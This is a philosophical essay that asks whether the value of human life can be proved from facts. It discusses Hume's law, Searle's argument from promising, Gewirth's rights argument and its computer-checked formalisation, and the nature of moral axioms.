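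The exact definition of "normative" matters, because the one in an earlier version of the proof excluded the kind of premise Ana needs. Restall and Russell (2010), in *Barriers to Consequence*, also known as "Barriers to Implication", counted a sentence as normative only if, in every model where it is true, some change of standards could make it false. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, objected that "every citizen ought to vote" would then not be normative, because it is true in a model without citizens and no change of standards can make it false there. The same goes for "the life of every conscious human being is precious" in a model without human beings. Russell's newer definition requires only one model in which a change of standards makes the sentence false, so both sentences now count as normative.

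Vranas also considers the reply that no version of Hume's law could cover sentences like "every citizen ought to vote", because "no one is a citizen" does entail that sentence. He answers that it also entails "every citizen ought to murder". Similarly, if there were no human beings, it would follow both that all human lives are precious and that all are worthless.

His other objection was that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory", because whatever is true in every possible world is true in every ideal one. This would make it obligatory that 2 + 2 = 4, and logicians dispute whether that makes sense. Under Russell's newer theorem, the entailment is another case of the exception.

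### Arguments from the meanings of words

All these proofs are about what follows by logic, but some conclusions follow only because of what words mean. Pigden gives the example "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife". Logic alone does not make this valid, because it has the same logical form as "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers". It becomes valid if we add "no bachelor has a wife", which is true by definition. Perhaps a definition could also take Ana from the facts about Ruth to the value of Ruth's life. Pigden therefore separates two claims. The first is that logic alone cannot get us from facts to moral conclusions, which he thinks he and Schurz have proved. The second is that logic cannot do this even with the help of definitions, which is much more debatable.

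Hume himself seems to have relied on such a definition. Pigden points out that Hume defined a virtue as whatever gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation". Combined with facts about what people approve of, this definition would let us deduce which traits are virtues. Pigden thinks it is wrong, since even a well-informed and impartial spectator could approve of something that is not a virtue. G. E. Moore's open question argument, which is associated with moral realism, is a general objection to such definitions.

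The best-known attempt to derive an "ought" from the meanings of words is *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), by the American philosopher John Searle. Searle begins with the fact that Jones uttered the words "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars". He infers that Jones promised to pay Smith, then that Jones placed himself under an obligation, that he is under an obligation, and that he ought to pay. Searle admits that these steps need extra premises, but he thinks that none of them is moral. Some are ordinary facts, such as that Jones speaks English and isn't joking or acting in a play. Others are true by definition, such as that promising is placing oneself under an obligation.

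The last two steps also need the premise "other things are equal", since Jones might have a good reason to break his promise. The philosophers James and Judith Thomson argued that this is actually a moral premise. Searle had already argued that if nobody can give such a reason, the premise holds without anyone having to evaluate anything. Even if the premise is evaluative, he thinks we can move it into the conclusion, which becomes "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay Smith". Pigden agrees that this would still be a moral conclusion.

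Pigden himself, following R. M. Hare, objects that the rules of promising might not bind anyone. William Godwin, a radical writer of the 1790s, thought that if an act is right, we should do it whether or not we have promised to, and that if it is wrong, promising doesn't make it right. Godwin understood what a promise was, so it can't be true by definition that we ought to keep promises. It is true by definition only that Jones ought to pay *according to the rules of promising*.

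Dueling makes this easier to see, because we no longer follow its rules. In 1829 the Earl of Winchelsea accused the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, of plotting to bring back Catholic rule, and would not apologize. Wellington challenged him. Using steps like Searle's, we could conclude from the two men's words that Winchelsea ought to fight or apologize. Few people today think the challenge gave him a moral duty to do either. Searle replied that an obligation requires some kind of consent, which Winchelsea had not given. Pigden doubts that consent is required, because people throughout history have thought they had duties to parents and kings that they had never agreed to.

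Even if Searle is right, his argument supports a duty to Ruth only for people who have made a promise. If Otto promised, when he became a nurse, to look after his patients, he may owe her care because of that promise, but a passer-by who had promised nothing would owe her nothing. If Pigden is right, the same objection applies to institutions that protect human life. From the existence of human rights law, we can derive only that people ought to protect Ruth according to human rights law. Ben thinks human life gets its value from rules of this kind, but their existence does not entail that he ought to follow them.

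Some words, such as "cruel" and "rude", seem to describe something and judge it at the same time. Philosophers call them thick, in contrast to thin words like "good" and "wrong". In 1958 the British philosopher Philippa Foot used "rude" to argue against the gap between facts and evaluations. If a remark causes offense by showing a lack of respect, it is rude, because that is what "rude" means, and calling it rude condemns it. So, she thought, a plain fact about the remark entails that it deserves some condemnation.

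The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out a common reply, which applies the same argument to "lewd". On this argument, an overt sexual display is lewd, and therefore bad in a way. But many people accept that some acts are overt sexual displays and refuse to condemn them for it, without contradicting themselves. Foot could answer that an act can be lewd even if people refuse to call it that, just as a dried plum is a prune whatever people call it. But then the act may be lewd only in a sense that implies nothing bad about it.

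A thick word, one that seems both to describe and to evaluate, can take us from facts to a value judgment only if it meets two conditions. Plain facts must be enough, given the word's meaning, for it to apply, and that meaning must include the evaluation. It is hard to find a word that clearly meets both. "Murder" might mean unlawful killing, in which case facts can settle whether a killing was murder, but someone can still ask what is wrong with breaking the law. If "murder" means wrongful killing, murder is wrong by definition, but someone first has to show that a particular killing was wrongful. "Person" can mislead people in the same way. An argument can look like a proof if it starts by using "person" to mean a being that thinks and feels and ends by using it to mean a being that matters for its own sake.

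Some philosophers, including Bernard Williams and Hilary Putnam, have used thick words such as "cruel", which both describe and evaluate, to challenge the separation of facts from values. If we can't split "cruel" into a neutral description and a judgment, much of what we ordinarily call fact already includes evaluation. This objection is important, but it doesn't help anyone derive value from neutral facts, because on this view "that was cruel" was never a neutral fact.

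### Why supervenience does not fill the gap

Supervenience may also seem to let us deduce values from facts. If two things cannot differ in value without differing in some other way, then the other facts about Ruth determine whether her life is precious.

But one set of facts can settle another without entailing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of particular and general facts. Two rooms can't differ in whether everyone in them is asleep unless they differ in who is there or who is sleeping. Yet "Ana is asleep" and "Ben is asleep" do not entail that everyone in the room is asleep without the further premise that nobody else is there.

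Supervenience implies only that if Ruth's life is precious, so is the life of anyone exactly like her. Otto can accept this because he thinks neither life is precious. Supervenience is also consistent with a universe in which nothing has value.

A realist might reply that being conscious and mattering are necessarily connected, so Ruth could not have the properties she has without being precious. But necessary truths need not be truths of logic. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that gold atoms contain 79 protons. Most philosophers think that nothing without 79 protons could be gold, but scientists had to discover this because it doesn't follow from logic or from the meaning of "gold". Pigden makes a similar point about morality. "If someone is conscious and wants to live, then her life is precious" may be necessarily true, but it isn't logically true, so it must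 still be added as a premise.

If the realist is right, some of Russell's models contain moral standards that could not have been correct. The second row of the table, for example, would describe an impossible morality. Ana's argument would still not be a proof, because Otto doesn't know that this morality is impossible and cannot find out by logic. Simon Blackburn thinks that supervenience is built into our moral concepts but that no natural description entails a moral one by meaning alone. He uses this combination to argue against realism.

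### What Hume's law leaves open

Pigden argues that many people are wrong to conclude from Hume's law that claims about value are not factual, because nobody draws that conclusion from similar barriers. Two of the Cambridge spies, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, fled to Russia. No list of facts about these two men entails that all the Cambridge spies did, and Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross did not. Similarly, no facts about the climate up to today entail by logic alone that there will be a catastrophe. Russell proves versions of these two barriers with the same method she uses for Hume's law, but instead of changing which worlds are ideal, she adds people or things to a model, or changes what happens in its future. "All the Cambridge spies fled" and "there will be a catastrophe" are still factual claims, and each is either true or false. So we can't conclude that "Ruth's life is precious"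 is not factual just because we can't derive it from neutral facts.

Someone could object that we can check what every spy did, and people who live long enough will find out about the climate, but no observation would settle in the same way whether Ruth's life was precious. That may be a good reason to doubt that value is a matter of fact, but it is about evidence and doesn't follow from Hume's law.

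An expressivist might instead treat Hume's law as a clue that moral sentences express attitudes, since that would explain why facts never entail them. Pigden thinks a simpler explanation is that a valid argument can't give us anything substantial that was not already in its premises. In the same way, we can't derive a substantial conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them. Schurz's result also holds for "Ruth believes that …", and few people think that claims about what Ruth believes merely express attitudes.

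Ana still needs the premise that the life of every conscious human being who wants to live is precious. Hume's law does not show that this premise is false or unknowable. To conclude that morality cannot be proved, Hume also needed his view that no substantial moral claim is self-evident. Other philosophers think that some moral claims, like the axioms of arithmetic, need no proof. Alan Gewirth tried to show that Otto is already committed to a premise like Ana's because of what he must claim for himself whenever he acts.

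## Whether consistency forces every agent to respect other people's lives

Otto, the nurse who doesn't care whether his patient Ruth lives, does care about other things, such as taking breaks, going home and watching football. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that having purposes like these is enough to commit Otto to respecting Ruth's life. Gewirth started from the judgments Otto has to make about his own purposes whenever he acts, rather than from neutral facts about Ruth. He tried to show that Otto contradicts himself if he makes these judgments but denies that Ruth has rights.

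### From acting for a purpose to rights for everyone

Suppose Otto leaves the ward to watch a match. According to Gewirth's argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets it out, he has to accept each of these statements in turn:

1. I am doing this for a purpose, which is to watch the match.
2. My purpose is good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so they are necessary goods.
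4. I have a right to freedom and well-being.
5. Every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

"Good" in the second statement means only "worth achieving" by whatever standards Otto has. A burglar thinks his burglary is good in this sense. Freedom is control over one's behavior through one's own unforced choices. Well-being is whatever people need to act successfully. Its basic level includes life, health, food and shelter. The next level includes protection from theft and lies, and the highest includes education and self-esteem.

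Gewirth reaches the fourth statement by arguing that denying it leads to a contradiction. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?* (1982), he imagines an agent who accepts "I must have freedom and well-being" but denies having a right to them. This agent must also deny that other people ought to leave the agent's freedom and well-being alone. Other people may then take these away, so it is permissible for the agent not to have them. This contradicts "I must have freedom and well-being".

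So far, Otto has claimed a right only for the sake of his own purposes, and Gewirth calls such a right prudential. To get to a moral right, which protects other people too, Gewirth asks why Otto has the right. If Otto says it is because he is a nurse or because he is clever, he has to admit that he would lose the right if he changed jobs or became stupid. But he would still be an agent, and every agent has to claim the right, so he would be contradicting himself. Being an agent must therefore be enough to have the right, which means that Ruth, as an agent, has it too.

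Gewirth concludes that we must respect the freedom and well-being of the people our actions affect as well as our own. He calls this the principle of generic consistency. It also requires us to help people who cannot secure these goods for themselves, if we can do so without giving up anything comparable. Someone who can save a drowning child must do so even if it ruins his clothes. So Otto would have to refrain from harming Ruth, and he also could not let her die in order to see the match.

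### The computer-checked proof

In October 2018, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller published *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, a version of the argument for Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs line by line. They added a stronger version in April 2019. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), they explain that they wanted to show that a computer can reason with a complicated ethical theory, not to defend Gewirth. They also mention that someone had proposed Gewirth's principle as a way to make an artificial general intelligence respect human rights.

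Fuenmayor and Benzmüller first had to decide what it means for an agent to "have to accept" something. They used a logic that the philosopher David Kaplan developed for words like "I" and "now". "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, although the speaker could have been somewhere else. They treat Gewirth's claims in the same way, as true from the standpoint of whoever is speaking. By their definition, Ruth has a right to well-being if it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with her having it.

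Isabelle verified two theorems about what is true from any agent's standpoint. The weak one is "I have a right to my freedom and well-being." The strong one is "every agent has a right to freedom and well-being." Only the strong theorem commits Otto to accepting that Ruth has these rights.

Gewirth had supplied some of the premises himself. Whatever an agent acts for is good for that agent, whatever an agent needs for a good purpose is also good, and every agent needs freedom and well-being for every purpose. The conclusion did not follow from these alone. The annotated source file, *GewirthArgument*, shows what Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add:

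- Being an agent is essential to anyone who is one. It follows that if Ruth is an agent from her own standpoint, she is also one from Otto's.
- If something is possible and is necessarily good for an agent, then it ought to be the case. "Necessarily" here means that it is good for the agent almost by definition.
- If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible. Gewirth had written something similar, that if I ought to do a thing, I ought to be free to do it.
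- Someone interferes with a thing if and only if it is not possible. This has the odd result that if a disease makes it impossible for Ruth to recover, somebody must be interfering with her recovery.

Any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also had to show that theirs were consistent. They used Nitpick, a program that searches for small models in which all the premises are true. It found one with a single standpoint, a single individual and two possible worlds. It needed two worlds because they had assumed that freedom and well-being are possible but not guaranteed. This model proves that the premises are consistent, but it contains nobody for the individual to harm, so it gives us no reason to think the premises are true in a world that contains both Otto and Ruth.

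A proof checker can't provide that reason either. It certifies that a conclusion follows from the premises but doesn't check whether the premises are true. If we gave Isabelle the premises that all nurses are immortal and that Otto is a nurse, it would certify a proof that Otto is immortal.

The most important of the added premises is that what is necessarily good for an agent ought to be the case. Comments in the source file paraphrase the step that uses this premise as "I ought to pursue" my freedom and well-being. But the "ought" in the formula is impersonal, and the premise covers every agent. Ruth's freedom and well-being are necessarily good for her, so anyone who accepts the premise already accepts that she ought to have them. Otto doesn't need to reason from his own case to hers. Someone who cares only about himself would reject this premise. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call it the weakest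 one they could find that makes the proof work.

### Whether needing something gives a right to it

The best-known objections come from the British philosopher Bernard Williams. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he denies that Otto has to claim a right at all. He agrees that rational agents want freedom, and that if being an agent is enough to give Otto a right, it is enough to give Ruth one.

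Williams also doubts that Otto has to think his purpose is good. Thinking something good is more than wanting it, because "good" brings in a point of view that other people could share. Even "good for me" refers to my longer-term interests, not just what I want now. This objection may not weaken the argument much, because Gewirth means so little by "good". Williams also allows that Otto may have to think his freedom is good for him, since it is one of his basic interests. But it does not follow that Otto's freedom is good from anyone else's point of view.

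An old puzzle about a shipwreck shows why the next step is difficult. Two sailors reach a plank that can keep only one of them afloat, and each will fight for it. It seems that neither has to think the other ought to let him have it. Each can think that the other is doing just what he would do himself, and doing nothing wrong.

Gewirth would say that the sailor must either claim a right to the plank or accept that the other man may take it. Williams replies that he can "make no rule either way". Silence about an act can amount to permission within a system of laws, but where there is no law, a person who refuses to claim a right has not given anyone permission. Williams quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who wrote of an attacking tiger, "I defend against him not my right, but myself."

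Gewirth anticipated this objection. He agreed that it would succeed if people could do without words like "ought" and "right", but he thought that not even an amoralist can. Suppose Otto has an infection that will kill him unless he takes a certain drug. If he wants to live, he has to accept that he ought to take it. He then has to accept that he ought to be free to take it, and so that other people ought not to stop him. He regards this as something they owe him, because his being an agent at all depends on it. To say that they owe it to him is to say that he has a right to it.

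The philosopher Martin Golding could not see what a merely prudential right would be. A customer who tells a waiter that he wants a cup of coffee has not given the waiter a duty, and Golding thought that amoralists could have rights against one another only if they had agreed on rules. Gewirth answered that slaves have claimed rights against masters who recognized no such rules. But a slave who claims a right usually means that his master is wronging him. This is a moral claim, so the example doesn't show that merely prudential rights exist.

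The main difficulty is that "ought" may change its meaning during the argument. The sailor ought to hold on to the plank because he will die otherwise. If "the other man ought to let go" uses "ought" in the same sense, it means that the first sailor will die unless the other man lets go. That is true, but it gives the other man no reason to let go. The "ought" would give him a reason only if it applied to him whatever his own purposes are, and nobody has yet shown that it does.

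The legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld, who published a reconstruction of the argument in 1991 that Gewirth endorsed, concedes part of this. In *Williams' False Dilemma* (2013), he accepts that a person's need for freedom gives other people no reason based on their own purposes. He also agrees that Williams's first objection defeats the argument Williams wrote out, but says that argument was not Gewirth's. *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights*, a restatement for general readers, makes the same complaint about Williams.

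Beyleveld's version starts from the principle that if something is necessary for my purpose, I ought to do it or give up the purpose. He argues that anyone who rejects this does not understand what it is to act for a purpose. Otto therefore ought to defend his freedom and well-being because he is an agent, and not only because it is in his interest. So he must oppose anyone who interferes with them against his will. If he thought that such interference was neither permitted nor forbidden, he would leave himself free not to oppose it. Beyleveld concludes that Otto must regard other people as forbidden to interfere.

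This does not clearly answer Williams. The sailor has to resist the man pulling at the plank because he will drown if he doesn't. He can know this while thinking that no rule forbids the other man to pull. His reason to resist is that he wants to live, not that there is no rule.

Williams also asked why, if needs create rights, Otto should not claim a right to everything he wants. Beyleveld replies that Otto could give up any particular purpose but needs freedom and well-being for all of them. Bauhn (2024), in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, adds that a prudent person knows her purposes may change. She might need a personal trainer to climb the Matterhorn, but simply as an agent she would claim a right only to what she will need whatever she wants later. This explains why a sensible person would care about her freedom and well-being in general. But someone who lives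 only for tonight's match may not be prudent in this sense, and Gewirth's argument was supposed to cover every agent.

### Whether an egoist can generalize differently

Otto might accept that his principles have to be general and still choose a different principle, that each agent ought to protect their own freedom and well-being. This principle applies to everyone, including him. Otto can agree that Ruth ought to fight for her life for the same reason that he ought to fight for his, without thinking that he ought to help her.

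Christine Korsgaard objects to Gewirth in a similar way. She says consistency can make me admit that your desires are reasons for you, but it does not force me "to share in your reasons". She adds that even if Gewirth's argument worked, it would give me duties concerning you rather than duties I owe to you, because I would be respecting you only to avoid contradicting myself.

Beyleveld replies in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation* that Otto owes the duty to Ruth, because she can release him from it by consenting to what he does. Beyleveld answers the egoist with what he calls the argument for mutual recognition. Otto must accept that, simply because he is an agent, he ought to defend his own freedom and well-being unless he chooses not to. In that sense, his will has authority over what happens to him. Ruth must think the same about herself for the same reason, so Otto must recognize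 that her will has authority over what happens to her. If he then harms her against her will, he puts his own will above hers in a matter he has admitted is hers to decide.

Beyleveld considers an objection that he traces to Colin Davies. If an earthquake makes it impossible for Ruth to defend herself, it is no longer true that she ought to, since nobody ought to do the impossible. Perhaps Otto can think the same when he is the one who makes it impossible. Beyleveld answers that Otto, unlike an earthquake, has a will. Otto can't consistently think that the decision is Ruth's alone and also that it is subject to his will.

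Whether this works depends on what "authority" means. Otto has to admit that it is up to Ruth whether to defend herself, but that is a claim about what she has reason to do. Beyleveld needs the further claim that her decision limits what other people may do. Each of the two sailors can accept that the other is entitled to decide whether to fight for the plank, without accepting that he himself must let go if the other decides to fight. Beyleveld thinks that any agent who understands what agency is will see that the two claims are inseparable, but an egoist can accept the first and ask for an argument for the second.

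### Whose lives the argument protects

Even if every step of Gewirth's argument works, it does not show that every human being matters for their own sake. On Beyleveld's version, the right depends on what its holder wants. Agents ought to defend their lives unless they are willing to give them up, and they may choose to die. Maria von Herbert, who had written to Kant in despair, killed herself in 1803. This did not violate the principle, which would have required others to respect her choice as long as she was able to make it. The argument supports her right to control her life, but it does not show that her life was precious when she no longer wanted it.

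Human beings who cannot act are a bigger problem. Arval Morris called Gewirth's view "elitist". Gewirth replied that more capable agents do not have more rights, because agents have rights by virtue of having purposes they want to fulfill, and having purposes is not a matter of degree. But he accepted that rights diminish in people who lack the abilities of an agent. He gave the example of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young American woman who lost consciousness in 1975 and never recovered it.

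Newborn babies do not control their behavior by informed choice either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gewirth's principle also covers people we can expect to act in the future, and Bauhn quotes a later book in which Gewirth wrote of "actual, prospective, or potential agents". That would include most babies. But Otto is supposed to contradict himself if he claims a right because he is an agent and denies it to Ruth, who is also an agent. A baby is not yet an agent, so Otto can deny the baby this right without contradicting himself. Gewirth would need another reason to include babies.

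The argument doesn't show that babies have no rights. Even if being an agent is enough to give someone a right, something else, such as being able to suffer, might be enough too. But the argument gives Otto no reason to accept that it is.

Beyleveld's partial answer starts from the fact that Otto can be certain only that he himself is an agent. He violates the principle if he treats an agent as a mere thing, but not if he treats a mere thing as an agent, so he should treat anyone who behaves like an agent as one. This helps with patients who might understand more than they can express. It helps less with a newborn baby, who doesn't yet behave like an agent, or with someone in Quinlan's condition.

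### Having rights and having to think so

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Gewirth's conclusion is that every rational agent must hold that all agents have rights, not that all agents actually have them. We may be unable to avoid believing something false. For example, someone making a decision probably has to think of her options as open, even if the laws of physics have already settled what she will do.

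Gewirth thought that the difference did not matter in practice, because a rational agent ought to do what she is justified in thinking she ought to do, and she is justified in thinking what logic forces her to accept. This is a good answer to Otto if he wants to know how to act, but it is not enough for Ana, who thinks that Ruth's life would be precious no matter what logic forced anyone to accept.

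The same distinction matters for Hume's law, which Gewirth believed agency offered a way around. But if he shows only that Otto must accept Ruth's rights to be consistent, his conclusion is about which judgments a person can consistently hold together and is not itself a value judgment. Similarly, someone can accept that "anyone who thinks murder is wrong must think that murdering Ruth is wrong" without thinking that murder is wrong. Hume's law doesn't prevent us from deriving such a conclusion from facts.

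The argument needs an evaluative premise to conclude that Ruth really has rights. In Gewirth's own version, the first such premise is Otto's judgment that his purpose is good. Otto does make this judgment, but that doesn't make it true. The computer-checked version also includes the premise that what is necessarily good for an agent ought to be the case. This premise fails Russell's test for a descriptive claim because we can make it false without changing any facts, by counting as ideal only worlds in which Otto flourishes and Ruth dies.

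Ana's argument failed because it needed a premise about the value of conscious human beings, which Otto doubted. Gewirth tried to avoid this problem by looking for a premise that Otto could not give up. Beyleveld's principle about taking the means to our ends comes close, since without it Otto would have no reason to leave the ward to see the match. But the principle does not concern Ruth. The premise that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added does apply to her, and Otto can reject it without giving up football.

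## Axioms, self-evidence and belief without proof

Without contradicting himself, Otto could reject every premise Ana needed about other people's value. She might therefore give up on proof and say that "human life is precious" is an axiom. Otto can then answer that his own axiom is that Ruth's life doesn't matter. Whether that is a good answer depends on what an axiom is.

### Three meanings of "axiom"

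For most of the word's history, an axiom was a truth so evident that it needed no proof. Euclid's geometry begins with such claims, for example that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. The American Declaration of Independence (1776) lists human equality among the truths held "to be self-evident". If Ana means this kind of axiom, she thinks Otto's axiom is false and that he would see this if he thought about it properly.

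Mathematicians today usually use "axiom" to mean a starting point that they adopt to find out what follows from it. Some algebraists assume that the order of multiplication makes no difference, while others study systems in which it does, and neither group thinks the other is mistaken. If Ana's axiom is like this, so is Otto's, and hers gives him no reason to change his mind.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's notes, published as *On Certainty* (1969), describe a different kind of belief, one we take for granted when we check others. Historians check the stories about Napoleon, but they don't check whether the Earth existed in his day. Wittgenstein compared beliefs like this to hinges, which have to stay put if a door is to turn. We absorb them as children while learning other things, rather than choosing them or reaching them by reflection. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants has argued that the wrongness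 of killing is a certainty of this kind. That fits Ana's ward, where the nurses may disagree about whether Ruth should have surgery, but their disagreement would be pointless if they didn't already take for granted that she matters.

A belief can play this role and still be false. Around 1950, Wittgenstein remarked that everyone believed it was impossible to get to the moon. *On Certainty* was published in 1969, the year people first walked there. Many people in slave-owning societies took it for granted that some human beings were property. Wittgenstein's idea may explain why hardly anyone asks for a proof that human life is precious. But Ben could accept that explanation, since he thinks human life gets its value from shared practices.

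### What independence shows in mathematics

Neither Ana's axiom nor Otto's follows from the facts about Ruth. Logicians call a statement independent of a set of axioms if the axioms neither prove nor refute it. In mathematics, an independent statement is only sometimes a matter of choice.

One simple set of axioms for arithmetic, which logicians call Q, is too weak to prove or disprove that x + y equals y + x for all whole numbers. The statement is still true, and nobody concludes from Q's weakness that we may choose whether the order matters when we add.

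Euclid's parallel postulate is a different case. Euclid assumed that if two straight lines cross a third, and the inner angles on one side add up to less than 180 degrees, the two lines will meet on that side if extended far enough. Mathematicians tried for two thousand years to derive this from his other axioms, until in the nineteenth century they developed hyperbolic geometry, in which some such lines never meet. The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane says in *Objectivity and Evaluation* that if we ask in pure mathematics whether such lines must meet, we learn only which kind of lines we were talking about. In physical space, however, the answer doesn't depend on our choice. Physicists have found that gravity curves space, so Euclid's geometry describes it only approximately.

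Mathematicians still disagree about the continuum hypothesis. There are infinitely many whole numbers and infinitely many points on a line, but Georg Cantor proved that there are more points. He hypothesized that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of points. According to *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023), Kurt Gödel showed in 1938 that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot refute the hypothesis, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it either.

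Gödel believed that sets are real, so he thought the hypothesis had to be true or false, not a matter of choice, and that such a result would only show that the axioms were incomplete. Hamkins (2024), in *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom*, reports that the set theorist W. Hugh Woodin first argued against the hypothesis and later for it. Hamkins doubts that any new axiom will settle the question, because set theorists have explored universes of sets in which the hypothesis holds and others in which it fails. He compares an axiom that ruled out either kind to a principle implying that only Brooklyn exists, when we already know about Manhattan.

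Hamkins also imagines a history in which the continuum hypothesis became an axiom. Early users of calculus relied on infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number, and critics mocked them for not explaining what these were. If Newton and Leibniz had said clearly that infinitesimals belong to a second, larger number system, mathematicians would have come to treat that system as basic. They would then have wanted to show that their description fits only one system, and they would have needed the continuum hypothesis to do it. If Hamkins is right, a claim can look like an axiom partly because of the order in which people discovered things, which should worry anyone who relies on how obvious it feels that human life is precious.

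### Where morality and mathematics differ

Mathematicians prove theorems from axioms, and Clarke-Doane points out that when they disagree about the axioms, they end up disagreeing about intuitions. His *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024) concludes that mathematical beliefs have no better claim to be self-evident or provable than moral ones. Someone who rejects moral facts only because we can't prove them from neutral premises should therefore reject mathematical facts too.

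He thinks the two subjects differ in another way. We could easily have adopted other axioms for sets without contradicting ourselves. If there were only one universe of sets, it would be a mystery how we picked the axioms that describe it. He suggests there may be many universes of sets, so any consistent axioms we picked would have been true of some of them. On this view, arguing about whether the continuum hypothesis is really true is pointless.

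Suppose morality is like this too. Then people can also have a rival property, "twin-preciousness", which guides another community as preciousness guides Ana but belongs only to people who are useful to others. Both properties are equally real, and Ruth has only preciousness. Otto can now accept as a fact that Ruth's life is precious and still wonder whether to act on preciousness or twin-preciousness. Geometers can say that Euclid's lines meet and some hyperbolic ones don't without choosing between the two geometries, but Ana and Otto have to choose, because Ruth either gets her treatment or doesn't. Clarke-Doane concludes that even the moral facts do not settle what to do.

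Clarke-Doane (2026), *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, defends this conclusion again, against the realist Timothy Williamson. One reply is that preciousness might be the more natural property, marking a deeper division in reality. Clarke-Doane answers with an example from Matti Eklund. If two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one community's word happens to apply to foods containing a certain chemical element, that doesn't give its members better taste.

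A realist could also reply that someone who knows she ought to save Ruth has no question left about what to do. Clarke-Doane answers that if "settles" describes a fact, there will also be a rival, "twin-settles", and if it expresses a commitment, then the commitment, not the fact, ended the deliberation. Ana may find this unconvincing, since being able to define rival properties doesn't seem to give her any reason to follow them. But "reason" is another word that Otto can replace with a rival. If Clarke-Doane is right, Otto would still have to decide what to do even if Ana's axiom were true. Clarke-Doane calls such decisions "objective", but he means only that we have to settle on one answer, not that a fact makes that answer correct.

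### Why every proof starts from something unproved

If someone keeps asking for a proof of each premise, the chain of proofs must go on forever, return to its start, or stop at something unproved. Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford, showed in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) that the same problem arises for the steps from premises to conclusions. His example was about triangles, but his point applies equally to Ruth.

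Suppose Otto finally accepts that (A) the life of every conscious human being who wants to live is precious, and that (B) Ruth is a conscious human being who wants to live, but not that (Z) Ruth's life is precious. Ana tells him that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Otto agrees to add this as premise C, then asks why A, B and C should make him accept Z. Ana now needs a premise D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on. By the end of Carroll's story, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps and has millions still to go.

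Ana's mistake was to treat a rule of inference as one more premise. At some point, a person has to draw the conclusion, and nobody can argue him into it if he won't reason at all. So Otto can't dismiss Ana's axiom merely because it is unproved, since the logic he uses is unproved too. But this doesn't support her axiom any more than it supports his. She still needs to show that some unproved beliefs are more reasonable than others.

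### Self-evidence

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick set four conditions for a self-evident claim. Its terms must be clear and precise. It must still seem evident after careful reflection, so that we don't mistake a strong feeling or a familiar saying for an insight. It must be consistent with the other claims we accept as self-evident. And equally competent judges must not reject it, which makes disagreement a serious problem for this approach.

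"Human life is precious" fails the first condition because it can express several different claims. "Each person matters for their own sake" is more precise, though "person" is still unclear. Ana also has to ask whether the claim seems evident to her only because she has heard it since childhood.

Sidgwick tested the everyday moral rules of his time and found that most failed. One principle that survived was that any one person's good is as important as anyone else's "from the point of view … of the Universe". This principle resembles Ana's axiom, but he used it to support utilitarianism, which allows us to sacrifice one person if others gain enough.

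Sidgwick's conditions can expose some errors, but a claim can seem to meet all of them and still be false. It seemed obvious to many logicians that for every property, there is a collection of exactly the things that have it. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves. If it is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is, so no such collection can exist.

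W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), thought it self-evident to a mature person who has given the matter enough attention that we have duties such as keeping promises and not harming people. Each duty holds unless a weightier one overrides it, so Ana could find it self-evident that she has a duty to Ruth without thinking that it outweighs every other duty. Ross compared these principles to the axioms of geometry, which was an awkward comparison by 1930 because mathematicians had already developed several geometries with different axioms.

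The American philosopher Robert Audi defines self-evidence more carefully. A claim is self-evident if it is true and understanding it adequately is enough to justify believing it. It need not be obvious. Few people see at once that if nobody had ever had a brother or sister, nobody would have had a first cousin, but anyone can work it out by thinking about the words. A person can also understand a self-evident claim without believing it, so Otto's doubts don't prove Ana wrong.

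But the example about cousins is true because of what its words mean, and "Ruth matters for her own sake" doesn't seem to be. If a sentence's meaning doesn't make it true, it is hard to see how understanding it could justify believing it. Intuitionists, who think we can know some moral truths without inferring them, answer that we know that nothing is red and green all over just by understanding the sentence, though this doesn't follow from any definition. Even if they are right about colors, Audi's definition won't help Ana find out whether her axiom is self-evident, since she would first have to know that it is true.

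### Fitting beliefs together

John Rawls thought moral beliefs could support one another. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he begins with judgments we make when we are calm and have nothing to gain, for example that slavery is unjust. We then look for principles that would account for these judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, we revise whichever we are less sure of and continue until they fit. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

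For example, a person might like Gewirth's principle that rights belong to agents but feel sure that newborn babies have rights. She could extend the principle to everything that can suffer, notice that it covers mice, and either accept that mice have rights or look for a better principle. Nelson Goodman had already described the justification of logical rules in much the same way, so the method is not limited to morality.

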